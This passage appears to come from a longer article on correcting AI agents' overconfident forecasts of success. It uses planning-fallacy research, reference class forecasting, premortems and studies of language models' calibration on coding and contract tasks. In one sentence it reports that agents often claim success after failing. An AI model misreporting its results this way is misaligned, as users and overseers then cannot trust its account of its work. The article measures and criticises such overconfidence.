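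For an agent, the class average is its success rate on similar tasks. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of the coding tasks in Kaddour's study but rated its finished work at 77% on average. AUROC also counts correctly ranked pairs, so the same shortcut turns it into a rough r. Gemini's AUROC of 0.51 gives an r of only 0.02. With a more generous r of 0.1, which needs an AUROC of 0.55, the corrected forecast is

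0.22 + 0.1 × (0.77 − 0.22) = 0.275

The forecast drops from 77% to 27.5%, but that is still 5.5 points above the success rate, even though 77% was a typical forecast for Gemini and not an unusually hopeful one. The formula works best for forecasts that are too extreme but right on average, like those of a publisher who overrates some novels and underrates others. Agents overrate most of their work. If someone has kept the agent's past forecasts as well as its results, a better formula measures each forecast from the agent's own average:

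corrected = success rate + b × (stated − average stated odds)

Here, b is the slope that best fits the record. When b is 0.1, Gemini's typical forecast of 77% becomes 22%, and a forecast of 97% becomes 24%.

Kahneman and Tversky expected experts to object that such corrected forecasts stay close to the average and almost never predict an exceptional result. They answered that an unreliable forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptional results only by also predicting many that don't happen. They also warned that nobody had systematically tested their procedure.

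### Construction budgets

In 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consulting firm Cowi wrote official guidance for the UK Department for Transport based on the outside view. In their method, reference class forecasting, planners collect past projects of the same type, work out how far each one went over budget, and add enough to a new project's budget to cover an overrun as large as most of those.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Addition for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Addition for an 80% chance |
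|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 45% | 40% | 57% |

A road with an estimated cost of £100 million therefore needs a budget of £132 million if its funders will accept a 20% risk of going over. Planners may add less only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than the planners of the past projects did. Cost forecasts had not improved in the 70 years for which Flyvbjerg had data, so few planners could offer such evidence.

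The method forecasts the percentage by which a project will exceed its budget, not its total cost. Kahneman and Tversky had suggested this for projects that seem too different to compare. Two new products may have nothing in common technically, but their overruns both depend on how realistic the planning was.

Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 was the first project to be assessed with these figures. Its planners had estimated a basic cost of £255 million, plus a 25% allowance for surprises, for a total of about £320 million. In October 2004, the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the rail figures to the basic estimate and calculated that the project would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. A tram line along much of the route opened in 2014, three years late, and cost £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices.

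The correction went in the right direction but was much too small. One project can't show that the figures were wrong, since one in five projects should exceed the higher budget. Ove Arup had also warned that its figures were probably too low, because the tram was at an earlier stage of planning than the projects in the reference class.

Flyvbjerg's paper documents large overruns but gives weaker evidence that the method reduces them, because it doesn't compare projects that used the method with projects that didn't, and Flyvbjerg had helped design the guidance. He also describes several limits of the method. Planners who understate costs on purpose to win funding won't want a more accurate forecast, and contractors may spend a larger reserve just because it exists. New technologies have few precedents, and past records can't be used to predict a result more extreme than any before it.

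### Reminders of past lateness

Buehler's students made better forecasts only when they did more than recall when they usually finished. In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, Friesdorf (2020) tested whether a more pointed reminder would work, asking people how late they finished compared with their own predictions instead of how close to the deadline they usually finished.

In the first of six studies, 186 students said that, on average, they finished later than predicted 36% of the time and earlier 25% of the time. Some reported this before forecasting how long an upcoming project would take, and others afterwards. The order made no significant difference to their forecasts, which were about 12 days in both groups after adjusting for deadlines.

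In another study, some of the 169 students read a mock magazine article about real research on the planning fallacy. All of them then imagined having to write a long report within 14 days. Students who read the article predicted that a typical student would take 11.9 days, compared with 10.0 among those who hadn't read it. But their forecasts for themselves averaged 10.5 days whether or not they had read the article.

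The other four studies gave people a procedure to follow. In the most detailed version, participants made a first forecast, listed five or six similar projects, and recorded how early or late they had finished each one compared with their prediction. They then saw their average and were told to use it unless they had better information. These procedures made forecasts less optimistic in three of the four studies.

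In the last study, American adults who only made a forecast expected to finish 1.8 days before their deadline, while those who used a version of the procedure expected to finish 0.6 days before it. Friesdorf could compare forecasts with finishing dates for 273 people. On average, those who hadn't used the procedure finished 0.44 days later than they predicted, and those who had used it finished 0.42 days earlier, so the procedure made forecasts pessimistic instead of optimistic but left the average error about the same size.

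The method also didn't help predict who would finish early. The correlation between forecasts and finishing times was between 0.33 and 0.50 in most groups, but only 0.09 in the group that used the fullest version. Friesdorf suggests that people made a crude adjustment instead of working from their own records. Some may also have guessed what the researchers wanted.

People's memories may have depended on when they were asked. Those who recalled past projects after making a forecast said they had usually finished 0.2 days early, while those who recalled them as part of the procedure said they had usually finished 0.5 days late. A log of an agent's results stays the same whenever it is read.

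### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues gave language models an exact record of their recent results. They offered each model nine contracts, one after another, each to write a Python function. The model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and its code passed every test, lost $1 if the code failed any test, and earned nothing if it declined. Before each decision, the model stated its odds of success. Its prompt contained all the earlier contracts, along with its decisions, code, results and total profit.

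The model could solve the problems in half of the contracts. The researchers ran all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable contracts. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all. A model that recognised every solvable problem would earn 50 cents per contract.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 increased their profits the most. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the time, which is the ideal rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

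At the ninth contract, every model's stated odds still averaged more than 50%. This looks like a planning fallacy, but eight results are not much evidence against a high initial forecast. Suppose a model starts with a forecast of 80% and gives that forecast the same weight as ten past results. After four successes in eight contracts, it should forecast (0.8 × 10 + 4)/(10 + 8), or 67%. Sonnet 3.5's stated odds fell somewhat, so it may have started too high and updated at a reasonable rate. That can't explain why GPT-4.1's forecasts barely changed.

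The prompt also told the models to keep past failures in mind, and that accepting a contract and failing meant they had been overconfident. Some models can evidently use a record when told to, but the experiment doesn't show that they would do so without those instructions.

Most models became only slightly better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones, and several smaller models became worse. The higher profits came mainly from declining more work. Declining at random wouldn't have helped, because

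average profit per contract = $0.50 × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

A model can learn from a short record of past results how high its estimated chance of success should be before it accepts a contract, even if it learns nothing new about which contracts are hard. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance of success on contracts it can complete and 75% on those it can't. If it accepts every contract above 50%, it takes them all and earns nothing. If it learns to accept only those above 80%, it earns the maximum, although its estimates and their AUROC haven't changed.

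### The break-even odds

The odds at which a job becomes worth accepting depend on what success and failure are worth. If success earns G, failure costs L, and the probability of success is p, the job pays on average when

p × G − (1 − p) × L > 0, or p > L/(G + L)

For Barkan's contracts, the break-even chance of success is 50%. It would be 75% if a failure cost three times as much as a success earned. If each attempt also costs C, whether or not it succeeds, the break-even chance rises to (L + C)/(G + L), where G is the gain from a success and L is the loss from a failure.

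Suppose a working software fix is worth $100 to a company, a faulty one costs $60 to find and undo, and each attempt costs $10. An attempt breaks even when the odds of success are 70/160, or about 44%. An agent that puts its odds at 77% would take the job. If its true odds are 22%, the company loses about $35 per attempt on average. The corrected forecast of 27.5% is slightly too high, but it would still lead the agent to correctly decline the job.

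Barkan and colleagues examined whether the models acted on the odds they stated. They grouped the contracts by how much profit the model had at the time, then looked for the stated odds in each group that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. The models lost money mainly because the odds they stated were too high, not because they ignored those odds.

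The agreement between the models' stated odds and their decisions is less impressive because each model gave both in the same short reply, where an obvious mismatch was unlikely. Also, if a model accepts nearly everything, a rule that it accepts whenever its stated odds exceed some threshold will fit almost perfectly.

The thresholds were generally above the 50% break-even point, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. Let u(w) be the value a model places on having a profit of w dollars. At its threshold p, it doesn't care whether it accepts, so

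p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

If a threshold of 70% reflects risk aversion, gaining another dollar is worth 43% (0.3/0.7) as much to the model as keeping one it already has. But a model that treated its own "70%" as an even chance would make the same decisions without being risk averse. The prompt also told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which would raise the threshold too.

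### Training on final outcomes

A record in the prompt usually disappears when the session ends, but training can make its lessons permanent. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds and moves household objects. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its odds of eventually completing the task. The agent tried each task six times, and the result of each attempt became the correct answer for every forecast made during it:

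reward = 1 − (stated odds − result)²

The reward is 1 minus the squared difference between the agent's stated odds and the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent earns the most by stating the true odds. If those are 20%, stating 20% earns 0.84 on average and stating 80% earns 0.48. Hathidara tested four versions of this reward, each with an extra term to keep the stated odds from bunching together or going to extremes.

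| Measure on ALFWorld | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Average stated odds, all steps | 48% | 8% to 16% |
| Calibration error, first three steps | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| Brier score, first three steps | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| AUROC between attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

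The agent's success rate stayed at about 20% after training. A control agent rewarded only for completing tasks and stating its odds in the right format remained as badly calibrated as before.

Much of the improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Failed attempts last longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of all steps came from successful attempts. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have a calibration error near zero. In the first three steps, where the success rate was 20.1%, always stating that figure would give a Brier score of 0.161. The trained agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157, which is only slightly better.

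The trained agents did learn something about individual tasks. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained model always gave odds of exactly 50% at its first step. After training, the odds it gave at that step, before seeing the result of any action, had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.70. It had apparently learned to recognise the kinds of tasks it usually fails, which is much like learning to choose a reference class.

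The agents didn't clearly learn to tell whether a particular attempt was going well. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, none of the four versions met the standard set before the experiment. But each comparison with the untrained agent used only 7 to 13 tasks, so it could easily have missed a small improvement. On a second text game, TextWorld, the trained agent became better at judging its progress in the first three steps of an attempt, but the advantage disappeared over the whole attempt.

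Hathidara trained a separate agent for each game. An agent that has learned to state about a 10% chance of success on ALFWorld might be badly underconfident on easier tasks, so the method may need new training for each kind of task. A larger model with 14 billion parameters also improved, but its AUROC rose only from 0.70 to 0.73.

### Rescaling the odds

Anyone who has a list of an agent's past forecasts and results can correct its odds without retraining it. Platt scaling does this with two numbers, a and b, chosen to fit the record:

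ln(new/(1 − new)) = a + b × ln(old/(1 − old))

Temperature scaling, which King and colleagues used on their ratings, changes only b, so it can't move a forecast from one side of 50% to the other. Adding a shifts every forecast up or down. Suppose an agent usually states 73% but succeeds 35% of the time, as GPT-5.2-Codex did on finished patches. If b is 0.2, then a must be about −0.82 to turn 73% into 35%. With those values, a forecast of 90% becomes 41%, and one of 50% becomes 31%.

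Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's ratings of its finished patches and reported that the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. They don't mention setting aside any of their 100 tasks for testing, so they probably fitted and tested the scaling on the same ones.

If so, a figure near zero was almost guaranteed. Fitting the parameter *a* makes the average corrected forecast equal to the success rate on the tasks used for fitting. GPT's ratings also barely distinguished successes from failures, so the corrected forecasts would all be fairly close to 35%, which limits the error within groups.

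The calibration error of 0.01 would usually be several times as large on new tasks. If the researchers drew another 100 tasks from the same source, the success rates of the two sets would typically differ by about five percentage points by luck alone, and the calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between the average forecast and the success rate. An error of 0.05 would still be a large improvement on 0.42. King and colleagues did fit their simpler formula on separate runs, and direct ratings adjusted with it had errors of 0.14 to 0.19.

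Rescaling with a positive b keeps the forecasts in the same order, so GPT's AUROC would stay at 0.58. A company can use the corrected odds to estimate how many of its patches will fail, which helps it decide whether to use the agent, but the odds are little help in choosing which patches to check.

### Choosing the reference class

The best class is large enough to give a reliable average but narrow enough to resemble the case at hand. Kahneman and Tversky's publisher could compare a new book with others by the same author, on the same topic, or of the same general type. A company could use an agent's results on all coding tasks, on those in one programming language, or on those in one project. If the true success rate is 35%, the average from 20 past tasks is typically off by about 11 percentage points, and the average from 100 tasks by about five. Even 20 results would reveal overconfidence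 as large as Kaddour's study found.

A record goes out of date when the model changes. METR's estimate of Claude Opus's time horizon more than doubled between versions 4.5 and 4.6, which came out less than three months apart. Forecasts based on the older model's results would have been too pessimistic about the newer one on many long tasks. A company can update the record by running the new model on the old tasks, which nobody can do with a human planning team. This works only if the solutions weren't in the model's training data, and the repeated runs cost money.

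When the tasks change but the model stays the same, the record may be more useful for measuring overconfidence than for predicting the success rate directly. In the command-line experiments by Suvarna and colleagues, Tmax-9B succeeded on 55% of one set of tasks and 32% of a harder set, so the first rate would have been 23 points too high as a forecast for the second set. But the model was overconfident by 22 points on the first set, and its stated odds on the second averaged 56%. Subtracting 22 points from 56% gives 34%, two points above the true rate. Each of the other two models was also almost equally overconfident on both sets.

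This is the same idea as forecasting cost overruns instead of costs. It worked here because the models had lowered their odds on the harder tasks, though not by enough. It wouldn't work for an agent that gives every task the same odds. One model's overconfidence also can't be used to estimate another's, since the three models' overconfidence ranged from 13 to 38 points on the same tasks.

Many agents start each session with no memory of earlier runs, so a separate program would have to record their forecasts and results. The results should come from tests or users, because agents often report success after failing. The program could put this record in the agent's prompt, but GPT-4.1 gained almost nothing from having one. Using the record to correct forecasts outside the model avoids that problem.

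The record will still be misleading if it covers only some of the work. If a company gives an agent only the jobs for which the agent states high odds of success, the company never learns how the agent would have done on the rest. If early successes encourage people to hand over harder jobs, the old success rate will be too high for the new ones. Occasionally giving the agent a randomly chosen job, where failure would do little harm, would help keep the record representative.

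## Does looking for ways to fail help?

A record of past results can correct an agent's average forecast, but it does little to show which upcoming tasks will fail. Looking for specific ways each task could go wrong might show this. It might also help with new kinds of work that have no record.

### The premortem

The research psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem to help teams find such problems before a project starts. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the steps. After the team has heard the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until the group has a full list. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

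In a premortem, team members imagine that their project has already failed and explain what went wrong, rather than discussing what might go wrong as they would in an ordinary review. Klein wanted to make it safe for people to voice doubts they would normally keep to themselves. In one session, a team member who had stayed silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that the project's software would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

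As Collins explains in *The premortem*, a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington measured how many reasons people gave for an event. Those who imagined that the event had certainly happened gave about 30% more than those who imagined that it might. Klein cited the experiment in support of the method, writing that imagining an event has already happened improves people's "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. But Mitchell and her colleagues didn't assess whether the reasons were any good, so their result isn't evidence of a 30% gain in forecast accuracy.

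Veinott, Klein and Wiggins compared the premortem with other methods in 2010. According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu under five conditions. The premortem, which asked students to imagine that the plan had failed, reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's weaknesses or listing both its strengths and weaknesses. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. These results show that a premortem changes confidence, but not whether it improves calibration, because that would require knowing how often such plans work.

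Confidence also fell in a smaller experiment in *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), where 53 students rated a university's plan to make everyone change their email password after a possible security breach. It fell more among students who imagined that the plan had failed than among those who imagined it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. No students were asked to list weaknesses without assuming failure, so listing weaknesses could by itself explain the drop. In a second experiment, with 43 students, working in a group made no significant difference.

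There is some evidence that premortems uncover real risks. Collins describes a 2016 experiment in which Gallop and Bischoff gave teams of experienced managers and engineers 45 minutes to assess a plan for adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of experts scored the risks without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more creative and plausible risks than the brainstorming teams, counting only risks that were both. They were also better at spotting serious problems that the planners of a similar real project had missed.

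### Reasons against an answer

A forecaster can't work out how far to lower the odds just by finding more risks. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) could compare confidence with accuracy because it used general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome.

In the first experiment, people answered ten questions in the ordinary way, then ten more after listing every reason they could think of for and against each of the two possible answers. Listing reasons clearly improved their calibration, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they rated at 90% or more.

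In the second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and wrote down one or two reasons before rating their confidence. Writing a reason against their answer improved their calibration, while writing a reason for it made no difference, presumably because people think of such reasons anyway. Writing one of each had only a slight effect, which could have been chance, and the reasons against often only qualified the reasons for. Extra effort can't explain the improvement, because writing a supporting reason takes effort too.

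Some people found it hard to argue against themselves. Koriat and colleagues asked 66 people to write only reasons against their own answers, but 11 of them wrote mostly or entirely reasons in favor.

The first experiment also suggests a limit to this method. People rated the strength of each reason, and their confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of their first reason for the chosen answer. It had about zero correlation with the strength of reasons against that answer, so people who found a strong objection were no less confident than those who found a weak one. Koriat and colleagues think that looking for objections lowers confidence in general, but that people still use the supporting reasons to decide which answers to trust most. If so, the method corrects overconfidence but does little to identify the wrong answers.

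Looking for ways to fail may also help less when people have a stake in the result. *Reasons for Confidence* used trivia questions, but *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) studied lawyers' predictions about their own cases. Lawyers who listed reasons they might not achieve their goals were no better calibrated than the others.

### Pessimistic scenarios

People can describe in detail how a project might go wrong and then ignore that description when they make a forecast. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (2000), Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues had 78 students each choose an assignment due within three weeks and write a realistic, best-case or worst-case scenario for completing it. The students predicted when they would finish if the scenario came true, and then when they would actually finish. The table shows average days before the deadline, with negative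 numbers for late work.

| Scenario | Prediction if it came true | Actual prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Best case | 2.4 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Worst case | −0.7 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

In one experiment, students who had just described everything going wrong were as optimistic as the other students. In another, students wrote both a best-case and a worst-case scenario, and their predictions did not differ significantly from those of students who wrote neither. They would have done better to use their worst-case dates. Students in that experiment finished an average of 0.7 days before the deadline, while the worst-case dates averaged 0.4 days before it and the best-case dates averaged 3.0 days before it.

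Perhaps the students ignored the worst cases because they found them far-fetched. To test this, Newby-Clark and colleagues asked other students to write scenarios about filing their tax returns. They told some to make a pessimistic scenario plausible and others to make it implausible. Plausibility made no significant difference to the students' predictions.

But outside observers did respond to the pessimistic scenarios. Each observer read one student's scenario and predicted when that student would file. On average, those who read an optimistic scenario predicted that the student would file 21.6 days before the deadline, while those who read a pessimistic one predicted 6.4 days. Newby-Clark and colleagues concluded that people disregard pessimistic scenarios about their own work because they want it to go well.

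But responding to the scenarios didn't make the observers' individual predictions accurate. Where the filing dates were known, observers who read optimistic scenarios predicted dates about nine days too early, and those who read pessimistic ones about seven days too late. The researchers had randomly assigned students to write one kind of scenario or the other, so a scenario's tone didn't indicate when the student would file.

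A model that reviews an agent's work in a separate run is in a similar position to these observers. Listing possible bugs will probably lower its estimate of the odds that a patch works, but it will help the model tell good patches from bad ones only if the model finds more serious problems in the bad ones.

### Telling a reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues tested this on the finished patches from their 100 coding tasks. In the standard prompt, they asked only for the odds that a patch was correct. In the bug-finding prompt, they told the reviewer that its job was to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, and to report them before giving an estimate.

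| Model | Overconfidence: standard | Overconfidence: bug-finding | Calibration error: standard | Calibration error: bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 39 points | 26 points | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 points | 40 points | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 points | 20 points | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The reviewers also gave high odds to fewer failed patches when prompted to find bugs. They gave 45% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of being correct, compared with 72% under the standard prompt.

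One patch was supposed to make a book identifier appear in search results on OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. It added one line to the list of fields that the search fetches. The standard reviewer judged that the line matched the code for similar identifiers and gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further and found that a later function would leave the new field out of the results. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

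The prompt doesn't always have such a large effect. For another patch that failed, the standard reviewer's estimate was 92%, and the bug-finding reviewer found only "minor concerns" and estimated 85%.

Bug-finding reviews also averaged 23.4 steps and cost 52 cents each, compared with 12.7 steps and 23 cents for standard reviews. Some of the improvement may therefore come from spending longer on each patch. A standard reviewer told to take about 23 steps would be a useful control, much like Koriat's group that wrote supporting reasons.

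Even with the new prompt, the estimates were poor, with Brier scores of 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Predicting each model's overall success rate for every task would have scored better, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

### More information or just lower estimates?

The improvement might come just from lower estimates, as with multiplying the ratings of a task's parts. To check, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the bug-finding prompt lowered estimates for patches that passed and patches that failed. If the reviewer finds real problems, its estimates should drop more for the patches that failed.

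| Model | Drop on passing patches | Drop on failing patches | p-value | AUROC: standard | AUROC: bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference between the two drops at least this large if the prompt lowered both groups equally.

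GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount whether or not the patch worked, so the prompt seems to have made GPT more pessimistic but no better at finding bad patches. Simpler methods can also lower the estimates. Statistical rescaling reduced GPT's calibration error further, and taking the lower of its estimates from before and after the work gave an error of 0.32, almost as good as the 0.30 from bug-finding.

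For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on failing patches than on passing ones, as they should if the reviewers had found real bugs. But neither difference was statistically significant, and only 22 of Gemini's patches passed. If the true differences are as large as the measured ones, a study would need roughly 270 tasks for Claude and 440 for Gemini to have an 80% chance of detecting them.

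The bug-finding prompt may have made Claude less likely to be misled by a tidy-looking patch. But Claude predicted success no better with the prompt (AUROC 0.64) than it had before starting work, when it had no patch to judge.

The bug-finding prompt may also make different models less likely to share the same mistake. Before the work began, all three models' estimates were on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. The share of tasks on which all three were wrong together fell from about 76% to 27%. Some of that drop could come from seeing the finished patches, which didn't exist when the models made their first estimates.

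### Several estimates at once

Asking for several scenarios is another way to make a forecaster consider failure. In one experiment, Newby-Clark and colleagues had 107 students describe how they would complete an assignment, then imagine two other ways it could have gone. The later scenarios contained more problems, and the completion dates based on them were not significantly biased. But the students' final predictions followed the first scenario and were too optimistic.

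Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tried something similar with models. The model gave five estimates instead of one, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right, and a program calculated the weighted average. In one example, the model read about a keen birdwatcher named Tomasz and had to estimate how likely he was to be a long-haul truck driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol estimated 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five, it gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

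Jhang tested several classic biases, including anchoring, hindsight and conjunction errors, but not models' forecasts of their own success. Of 45 tests planned in advance, 11 confirmed an effect. Only one of those effects was clearly larger than the minimum size Jhang had set, and it was harmful. Some of the tests only checked whether a model had a bias, so fewer than 45 were attempts to reduce one.

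Asking for five estimates made gpt-oss-120b less accurate when Jhang told it that something had happened and then asked how likely it was. The right answer is 100%, and the model's average error rose by about ten points. Claude Sonnet 5.5's error on the same test fell by about four points.

Anchoring also changed in opposite directions in two models. Jhang showed models an irrelevant random number and measured its influence on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the estimate moves in full proportion to the number. With five estimates, the influence fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b. These comparisons weren't among the confirmed results.

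The number of estimates had no confirmed effect on how models rated conjunctions. But when models rated A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" in one answer instead of four separate conversations, they gave "A and B" lower odds relative to its less likely part. The drop was 2.3 to 3.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rating the statements together may have made it easier to follow the rule that "A and B" can't be more likely than either part.

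Asking an agent for five estimates of its chance of success and averaging them could reduce overconfidence. If its first estimate is 99%, the others have much more room to be lower than higher, so the average will probably be below 99%. A lower average alone wouldn't make the agent better at telling which tasks it will complete and which it will fail.

### A premortem before the agent starts

Kaddour and colleagues used the bug-finding prompt only on finished patches. They didn't instruct the forecaster they asked before the work to look for reasons the attempt might fail, so their results don't show whether a premortem would improve a forecast made while a user is still deciding whether to give the agent the task.

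A controlled test could use four prompts on the same tasks, each in a separate conversation:

- Give the odds of success.
- List reasons the attempt will succeed, then give the odds.
- List reasons it might fail, then give the odds.
- Assume it has failed, explain why, then give the odds.

Comparing the lists of reasons for success and failure would separate the effect of looking for problems from the effect of extra reasoning. Comparing the last two prompts would show whether assuming failure adds anything. As with the finished patches, the important question is whether the agent lowers its odds more on tasks it goes on to fail.

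A model might treat the imagined failure as a fact. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma lowered its confidence too much after learning that another model disagreed with it, and being told that a task has failed could have a similar effect. But in Jhang's hindsight test, the prompt revealed what had happened and told the model to set this aside and predict from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash then gave the outcome slightly lower odds on average than when they didn't know it. These models may be able to forecast without assuming that the imagined failure is real, at least if the prompt tells them to set it aside.

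The test should also keep the forecast separate from the work, because an agent that sees its own list of possible failures might avoid some of them. Klein's teams used their lists to improve the plan. Suppose an agent succeeds on 35% of tasks without seeing its list and 45% when it sees it. A forecast of 35% would be well calibrated if the agent worked without the list, but ten points too low if it worked with it.
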